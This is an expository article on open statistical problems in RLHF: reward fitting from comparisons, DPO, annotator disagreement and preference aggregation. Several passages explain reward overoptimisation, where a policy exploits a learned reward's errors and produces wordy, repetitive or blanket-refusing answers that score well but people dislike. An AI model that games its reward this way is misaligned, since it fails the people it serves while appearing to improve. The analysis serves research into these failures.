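# Open statistical problems in reinforcement learning from human feedback: annotators who disagree, distribution shift and reward overoptimisation

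## How RLHF turns comparisons into a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation, called the response. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write down what makes a response good but people can recognise a good one.

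Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text. Annotators picked the best of four continuations, and a penalty kept the trained model close to the original. Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The paper's annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was not trained with RLHF.

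In statistical terms, RLHF is an estimation problem followed by an optimisation problem that uses the estimate, and most of the difficulty comes from combining the two. Three questions remain open: whose preferences the estimate represents when annotators disagree, whether it holds for responses and users unlike those in the data, and what anyone can guarantee once a model has trained against it.

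### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues first had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked an annotator to rank each set. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they treated the comparisons from each prompt as one training example.

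Each comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a label for the winner. The usual assumption about how the label arises is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. It supposes that every response has a score r(x, y), its reward, and that

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Inconsistent labels therefore do not contradict the model, since either response has a substantial chance of being preferred when the rewards are close.

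Estimation is by maximum likelihood. Write w_i for the winner and l_i for the loser of the i-th comparison. The reward model is the function r that maximises

Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, w_i) − r(x_i, l_i)).

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, put this in a familiar form. A language model turns any text into a long list of numbers, its features φ(x, y); LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, produces 4,096 of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), the difference in reward between winner and loser is η·[φ(x, w) − φ(x, l)]. Fitting the weights η is then logistic regression on feature differences. (In practice engineers adjust the whole network along with the weights, so the features move too, and the textbook guarantees for logistic regression become a guide at best.)

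The linear form also shows which comparisons are most informative. A pair in which one response wins with probability p adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), and only along the direction in which the two responses' features differ. This factor is 0.25 when either response is equally likely to win, and about 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. If the two responses in every pair have the same value for some feature, the data can't be used to estimate that feature's weight, however many comparisons there are.

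The likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to r leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore identify r(x, y) − r(x, y') for two answers to the same prompt, but not the level of either reward. A score of 3 on a medical question and 1 on a request for a poem does not mean that the medical answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the demonstration answers written by annotators averaged zero. The scale of the reward is also a convention. A factor β multiplying the reward difference represents how sharply a person chooses between two answers, but comparisons can identify only the product of β and the difference. For a single annotator, setting β = 1 fixes the scale.

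### Training against the reward

The next step treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model that has learned by imitation, and looks for the policy that maximises

J_r(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference: the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and is zero only when the two policies agree. The weight λ sets its price.

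Without the penalty, the best policy would always return the single highest-scoring response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can, for example, maximise a reward for safety by refusing to answer anything. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, though it may not be enough. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

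The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = λ·log(π_r/π_ref) + λ·log Z. Put this into the objective and it collapses to

J_r(π) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π_r.

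Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward difference divided by λ. Adding a function f(x) to the reward doesn't change the trained policy, because Z(x) cancels it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this, so it does no harm at this stage that comparisons leave the level of the reward undetermined. Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response, so most early systems approximated the solution with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy's probabilities in small steps.

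Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. If every reward function corresponds to a best policy, the formula also works backwards, and a policy can stand in for the reward. Substitute r = λ·log(π/π_ref) + λ·log Z into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(λ·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − λ·log[π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)]).

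Everything on the right is computable, so we can fit π directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. (The DPO paper uses β for λ.) In the paper's test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, so the margin matters less than the demonstration that fitting π directly works.

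DPO simplifies the engineering considerably but leaves the statistical problem unchanged, because it fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same labels, with the reward defined implicitly by the policy. Liu and colleagues note that DPO and training with an explicit reward model can still give different results when data are finite or the policy network cannot represent the solution. In those cases, an explicit reward model can need fewer comparisons.

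Best-of-n sampling uses the learned reward without training a policy. It draws n responses from an existing model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning and gave its KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which assumes no ties in the scores. The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so it remains fairly modest even with sixteen times as many samples.

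### Three responses

When there are only a few possible responses, the solution can be computed exactly, and we can track how the learned and true rewards change with λ. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses such a setting to prove that a maximum-likelihood reward can lead to overoptimisation when data are limited, and three responses are enough to show how this happens.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The true utility u, the quantity the designers want to raise, is 0, 1 and −1 for these responses, so the reward model is right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. At λ = 1, the solution multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, e and e², giving 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the policy.

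| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected learned reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | −0.24 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | −0.64 |

Someone monitoring only the learned reward would see steady improvement. As λ goes to zero, the policy converges to the third response, which has a learned reward of 2 but a true utility of −1. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. With n = 4, it selects the third response 59% of the time, and mean true utility is again −0.24.

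Here utility falls from the start because the bad response is common. Suppose instead that it is rare, with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. True utility then rises from 0.40 to 0.44 at λ = 2, before falling to 0.41 at λ = 1 and 0.09 at λ = 0.5. Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from the first response to the second, which is better, so a developer who stopped at λ = 2 would have good reason to trust the reward model. Stronger optimisation moves probability to the third response, which is the bad one.

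### What the loss depends on

How much worse can the trained policy be than one trained on the true utility? Xiong and colleagues judge a policy by the same penalised objective with the true reward in place of the learned one. Call this J_u. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises J_r, and let π* be any policy one would like to compare it with, for instance the best one under J_u. Adding and subtracting the learned objective gives

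J_u(π*) − J_u(π̂) = [J_u(π*) − J_r(π*)] + [J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂)] + [J_r(π̂) − J_u(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since π̂ maximises J_r. Each outer bracket scores one policy in two ways, so its KL penalties cancel and only the gap between u and r remains. Hence

J_u(π*) − J_u(π̂) ≤ E_π*[u − r] + E_π̂[r − u].

The loss is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the comparison policy's responses, plus the amount by which it overrates the trained policy's responses. A shift f(x) in the reward cancels between the two terms. In the original example at λ = 1, the best policy under u has probabilities 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The underrating term is −0.16 and the overrating term is 1.59, so the loss is at most 1.43. The actual loss is 0.89.

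All three open problems are visible in this inequality. The first concerns u, which the inequality takes as given. If one person made every comparison and chose as Bradley and Terry suppose, u could be that person's utility. But annotators disagree, so someone has to decide what u means before it makes sense to ask how far r is from it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and that the annotators were not the users who wrote the prompts.

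The two averages are also taken over responses from π* and π̂, whereas the comparisons use responses from other models. For InstructGPT, these were mostly models trained by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons of that kind very well and still have a large error under π* or π̂. In the example, the reward function stays fixed, but its average overrating rises from 0.60 under the reference policy to 1.59 at λ = 1 and 2.40 at λ = 0.5 because the distribution of responses changes.

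They did not move at random, either. Dividing the solution for r by the solution for u shows that π̂(y|x) is proportional to

π_u(y|x)·exp([r(x, y) − u(x, y)]/λ),

where π_u is the best policy under the true utility. Training on the learned reward thus gives the ideal policy, reweighted by the exponential of the error. An overrating of 3 multiplies a response's weight by about 20 at λ = 1 and by about 400 at λ = 0.5. An underrating of 3 divides it by as much, and the good response becomes one that hardly anybody sees. Errors that average out to zero in the data therefore do not average out after training, because the policy has concentrated on the positive ones. In language models, Liu and colleagues report, the result can be repetitive, wordy or stylistically overdone answers that score well and that people dislike.

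### AI labels and checkable answers

Later methods let a language model do the annotators' work. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two responses. Those picks replace human labels. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matches human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. The likelihood, the objective and the bound stay the same, but the reward model now estimates the AI evaluator's preferences. Any difference between these and people's preferences becomes part of r − u, and more labels from the same evaluator will not reduce it. Many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

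The other development departs further from RLHF by replacing the learned reward with a check of whether the answer is correct. A checker can often do this for mathematics problems and programming tasks, and training can use the result, 0 or 1, as the reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a prominent example. There is no latent reward to estimate from noisy choices, but exploration becomes the difficulty, since a model may have to produce many wrong answers before it finds a right one. The reward can also still omit qualities that matter, as when code passes its tests but is unreadable.

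Such rewards exist only where something can be checked, so Liu and colleagues treat them as a complement to RLHF. Lambert makes the same distinction in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, where he says that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. Tone, helpfulness and much of what people mean by safety also have no single right answer, and a learned preference reward, either explicit or implicit in DPO, is still the standard tool for them in 2026.

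Outsiders cannot easily tell how heavily the leading laboratories rely on human comparisons. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as the most opaque part of the training process, and very few developers of open models release both their human comparisons and their method of collecting them. Businesses still seem to want such data. Arena, which grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparisons to businesses. However, its customers are paying to evaluate models, so the revenue is little evidence of how anyone trains them.

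## What annotation records show about disagreement

The early RLHF papers summarised disagreement in one number, the share of comparisons on which two people chose the same response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, from 2020, reported that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with a margin of 4 points. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT. A second group, hired from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates are well above the 50% expected by chance, but annotators still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs. Careless contractors cannot fully explain this, because researchers agreed with one another no more often.

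Even this calculation is impossible with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, also from 2022, because only one person judged each prompt and the release does not identify that person. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in the dataset.

Different causes of disagreement can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose that in every pair, each annotator has an 84% chance of choosing one particular response. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. The rate is also 73% if every annotator is perfectly consistent but 16% of people hold the opposite preference on each pair, or if 46% of pairs have an obvious winner and everybody guesses on the rest. In the first case there is one preference to estimate, and more labels will improve the estimate. In the second there is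 a minority preference, and someone has to decide how to handle it. In the third, the labels on more than half the pairs carry no information about which response is better. If each pair has only one anonymous label, no number of labels can distinguish the first case from the second, because both give every label the same probability.

### Datasets that keep the annotators apart

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each of its 68,371 scored responses to the pseudonymous identity and detailed profile of the person who scored it. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Participants filled in a questionnaire and then held about six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial. Up to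 four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

Since participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM was not set up to have two people judge the same response, and it yields no agreement rate. The questionnaire gives some indication of where people differ. Asked how important it was that a model be factual, fluent or helpful, participants gave averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model's alignment with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. (These stated priorities correlated only weakly with what the same people said had mattered once they had chosen between actual answers, so one shouldn't lean on them too hard.)

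Zhang, Milli and their colleagues at Meta hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build Community Alignment, a dataset collected in two waves during 2025. Annotators picked their favourite of four responses, under instructions to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. Two thirds of the 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how a group divides over a single prompt.

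Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement most directly in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between an annotator's two scores serves as their preference. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

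Four annotators are more likely than two to include a dissenter, so the 39% does not mean that MultiPref's annotators were more prone to disagree than InstructGPT's. In the 84% example above, four annotators would be unanimous on only half of all pairs. A stricter count includes only pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, and they are the ones where treating dissent as a mistake seems least plausible.

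### What the disputed pairs have in common

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read diverging pairs by hand to find out why people disagreed. They drew up ten categories from 100 examples per dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new examples from each dataset. A pair could receive several codes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
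|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
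| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

This list is most useful for showing how ordinary the disagreements are. A request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" got one answer that described a server and another that imitated one, and both are fair readings of the request. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long an answer should be and whether it needs headings. Moral conflict appears mainly in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The mix of causes therefore depends on what annotators were given to read.

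The team concludes that most disagreements come from individual tastes and that error plays a smaller part. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. With 50 examples, the margin of error on a share of 38% is about 13 points either way. A more serious problem is that the coders could see that two responses differed in length but not why anybody chose one of them. If a careless annotator picks at random between a long answer and a short one, any resulting disagreement looks exactly like a dispute about length. It would help to code the pairs on which everyone agreed, because length differences may be nearly as common there, and to ask the same annotators to judge the pairs again.

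### How much comes from each source

Labels can conflict for at least four reasons: annotators may have different values, report their preferences unreliably, use the rating scale differently, or face a question with no clear answer. Evidence on how much each contributes is fragmentary and comes from different datasets.

The largest study of values is a survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran before building their dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people from the same five countries, in samples that were nationally representative on characteristics including age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers designed the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. Most prompts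 used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either secular against traditional values or self-expression against economic and physical security. In every country, participants' average choices centred on the balanced answer but spread into all four quadrants formed by these dimensions. Country accounted for little of the variation, so training a separate model for each country would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

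Some of that spread is chance. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, a participant's score on each rests on about seven choices. With so few choices, people choosing at random among the three shaped answers would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey also measures disagreement over answers deliberately made to differ in values, which ordinary answers seldom do. The English answers of 21 models all leaned secular and self-expressive, in a region that contained only 41% of participants' scores. When models wrote sets of four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer on the traditional side.

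A comparison can only record disagreement that its responses make possible. In any older dataset, low disagreement about religion may therefore mean that annotators agree, or that nobody showed them a religious answer. For Community Alignment, the team prompted one model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% in their tests. This prompting makes the dataset better for finding out what divides people and worse for estimating how often ordinary answers divide them.

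Measuring an annotator's reliability requires asking the same person twice, and hardly any preference dataset does so by design. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where a participant had happened to score the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers think the first person had no opinion worth measuring. They think the second made up a preference on the spot, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what comes to mind.

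It is harder to say how common such reversals are. Of 683 repeated or near-repeated pairs, 20% differed by at least 15 points. But the paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683, and both figures can be right only if the inconsistent pairs differ by an average of nearly 60 points or more. The 44 inconsistent pairs that are exact repeats differ by an average of 35. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the 20% is best treated as a rough indication. (The paper sorts those 44 cases by cause and calls 25 of them non-attitudes, but it selected them for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how often people rate without an opinion.) A score may also change without a change in preference, because PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, and the same greeting may score lower next to a better one.

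A cleaner test uses PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. It contains three pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 71% of ratings on these pairs stayed within 15 points, while 17% moved by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The annotators rated requests rather than comparing responses, and three pairs is a small sample. Still, shifts this large are hard to reconcile with a fixed utility and a little noise.

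The errors also don't seem to cancel out. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unreliable labels push the aggregate towards leniency. Part of the effect could come from the scale, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who excludes annotators to improve quality is also choosing a stricter or laxer standard of harm.

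In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one annotator rated the same images again after a longer interval of six months, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. This 2026 study covers only images and one person, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 and 0.39 between different people above. But it suggests that perfect agreement is the wrong benchmark, because people don't agree perfectly even with themselves.

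Differences in how people use a scale are easier to measure. One person's 60 may be another's 80, and some people use the whole slider while others stay near the middle. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, fitted a separate offset and slope for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a reward model's output into that person's scores. The typical prediction error was 23.3 points, down from 25.5 with one conversion for everybody, which reduces the squared error by roughly a sixth. Some of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's output, so that part came from knowing how generous each person is. The share of pairs predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scores doesn't change which of two responses that person scored higher.

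Differences in how annotators use a rating scale don't affect direct comparisons between two responses, but they do affect preferences that researchers derive from scores. In HelpSteer2, a significant preference means a gap of at least two points, so an annotator who gives only 3s and 4s can never register one. Some of the apparent indifference in that dataset may reflect reluctance to give extreme scores.

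Disagreement over questions without a clear answer is hard to separate from other kinds. About a fifth of the disputed pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had a prompt with several sensible readings, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes cases in which several responses are acceptable. Two annotators who are content with both answers but must pick one will choose differently half the time by chance, even though their views don't differ. Allowing ties helps in that case, but not when annotators interpret the question differently, for instance when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. Each would answer the same way if asked again, so a repeat test would show both to be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

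### Annotators and users

Developers often select annotators for agreement. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how well their labels matched the researchers' own, and the original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement. The Community Alignment team removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, which included attention tests and audits of their written reasons. Some such filter is surely necessary, but it means that published agreement figures describe only the people and pairs that remained. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers choose and validate annotators in very different ways and often give partial reasons or none for their choices.

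The people who remain also differ from the public. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. PRISM was designed to widen the pool, but 84% of its participants had already used a language model in some form, and Kirk and colleagues report that the sample still leans white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from swaying the scores. This limit largely removes the most common apparent cause of disagreement in the table above.

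Community Alignment came closest to recruiting annotators who resemble users. The team gave its vendor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, based where possible on each country's generative AI users, but the annotators recruited missed those targets by a wide margin. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions and the written explanations that auditors checked were in English. After a second round of recruitment, the team could select 2,215 people who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity, but found education too hard to balance.

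Matching annotators to users on demographics may not achieve much. Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM participants against their use of the scale. Only the relationship between gender and people's offsets survived correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. These results suggest that a panel matched to users on gender and age can still label differently from them, though neither result concerns values, where group differences could be larger.

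The obvious check is to have annotators and users of the resulting model judge the same pairs, but none of these datasets includes such a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues used their second group to test whether the results carried over to other contractors. The YouGov survey covered the general public in the five countries where Community Alignment's annotators live, but the two groups chose among different responses, so their answers do not show how far the annotators' preferences differ from the public's.

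## What pooled comparisons can and cannot identify

Even if a developer had a panel that matched the users exactly and unlimited labels on every pair, a single reward function would still have to represent people who disagree. Researchers have worked out much of what that function estimates, and it is usually not the average of what people want.

### From pooled labels to one reward

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data rather than an assumed reward. For each prompt and each pair of responses that annotators compare, enough labels identify the probability ω(y, y') that y wins. In a mixed population, ω is the average of the individual annotators' probabilities. Anonymous comparisons contain no information about preferences beyond ω.

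The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the pooled preference probabilities exactly only if each response has a positive score h such that the odds of y beating y' equal h(y)/h(y'). The odds must therefore multiply along a chain, so if a beats b at odds of 2 to 1 and b beats c at 3 to 1, a must beat c at 6 to 1. A single Bradley–Terry annotator always satisfies this condition, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of such annotators can violate it.

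Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to satisfy the condition by design, which is to draw the winning and losing responses independently from two separate sources. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the first source is to produce a response than the second. A developer who labels a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers would meet the condition. The resulting reward would distinguish the two models' answers, but it would not establish whether people prefer the strong model's.

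When the condition fails, maximum likelihood finds the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that it chooses the reward r that minimises

Σ w(x, {y, y'})·KL(ω(y, y') ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))),

where w is the share of comparisons spent on that pair and the KL divergence measures how far the fitted probability lies from the observed one. In other words, fitting projects the observed probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family, and pairs that annotators compare more often count for more.

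A projection can lie far from the data, as an example with three responses shows. Suppose everyone values response b at 1 and response c, a slightly worse version of b, at 0.9. Response a is worth 3 to 
51% of people and 0 to the other 49%. People always choose the response they value more, and the developer compares the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then about 0.80 for a, 1.51 for b and 0 for c.

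| Pair | Observed probability that the first wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| a against c | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| b against c | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fitted reward ranks b first, although a majority prefers a to b and a has the higher average value (1.53 against 1). More labels with the same mix of pairs would not help, because b stays first even with unlimited data. The ranking depends on how often the developer compares each pair, even if people's preferences stay the same. If the developer compared a with b more than about 25 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted reward would rank a first.

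### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* by proving that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting method in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter places below them. In the example, b beats a 49% of the time and always beats c, averaging 74.5%, while a averages 51%.

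The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each response any score regardless of the others. A small penalty on the squared rewards guarantees that a solution exists even when some response always wins.

The proof takes one step. At the best fit, the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's reward is zero, which gives

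Σ P(y beats y') = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) + c·r(y),

where both sums run over the other responses and c is proportional to the size of the penalty. Apart from the penalty, each response's fitted win rate must equal its observed win rate. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher observed win rate must have a higher reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive this system of equations and show that the fitted reward is its solution, which is a stronger result than agreement on the ranking.

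Reward modelling for language models violates all of these assumptions to some degree. Developers sample responses from particular models, most pairs receive only a few labels, and a reward network shares its weights across all prompts, so raising one response's score changes many others. The projection result still holds under selective sampling and shared weights, because it allows any weighting of pairs and any family of reward functions, but it does not account for the shortage of labels. The Borda theorem is most useful for showing that the problem remains even in the ideal case.

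One assumption is easy to relax. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the responses in the data come from some other distribution, the ranking follows a Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it appears. In their example, two equally common types of people value three responses at 6, 1 and 4 and at 3, 9 and 4, respectively. The second response ranks first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first response ranks first when that share is 4%. The average values are 4.5, 5 and 4 in both cases. Such a small change can reverse the two leading responses because they are almost tied in this example.

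Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could matter with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared in hypothetical comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the third of the four listed answers ranked first under uniform sampling, though no group liked it best. The calculations concern survey answers and treat everyone in a political group as having the same values, so the 20% isn't an estimate for language models. They do suggest that reversals can occur with real opinions and that most rankings are fairly robust.

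Near-duplicates are a special case of uneven sampling, and language models produce many of them, because several samples from one model are often minor variations on the same answer. In the earlier example, a ranks first if the developer compares only a and b. Adding c, the slightly worse version of b, puts b first because b usually beats c. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard fitting has this weakness in general, and they propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They tested this on a single prompt, using language models as annotators, and the weighted fit changed much less than the standard one when they added near-copies. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that comparisons among near-copies provide little new information about people's preferences but still affect the fit.

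Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. If a's supporters, who are the 51% majority, pretended to prefer c to b, then b's average win rate would fall from 74.5% to 49% and a would come first.

### When the ranking matches average utility

A natural target for a single model is the average of everyone's utility, u. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by u if each person's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. Momentary lapses of attention might meet these conditions. Differences in values probably don't, because someone who dislikes one religious answer will tend to dislike the next, and some answers divide people far more than others.

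They illustrate the failure with a college-admissions assistant that learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. A minority needs the information badly. Pooled comparisons count how many people prefer each response, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out, even though mentioning it has higher average utility.

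A comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose the response they value more, each person contributes to a response's Borda count its percentile among that person's own utilities, whereas average utility uses the utility itself. A response at somebody's 99th percentile contributes 0.99 whether it is slightly or enormously better than the rest. They note that ignoring the strength of preferences can also be a protection, since averaging utilities gives great influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

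Pooled comparisons may not reveal which of two responses has the higher average utility. Suppose 80% of people prefer a to b by 0.1, 20% prefer b to a by 1.0, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. The pooled labels favour a in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of a. The average utility gap is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.12, which favours b. If the minority preferred b by only 0.1, the average would favour a by 0.06, but every label would be the same. Because the two populations produce identical data, no algorithm can rank a and b correctly by average utility in both.

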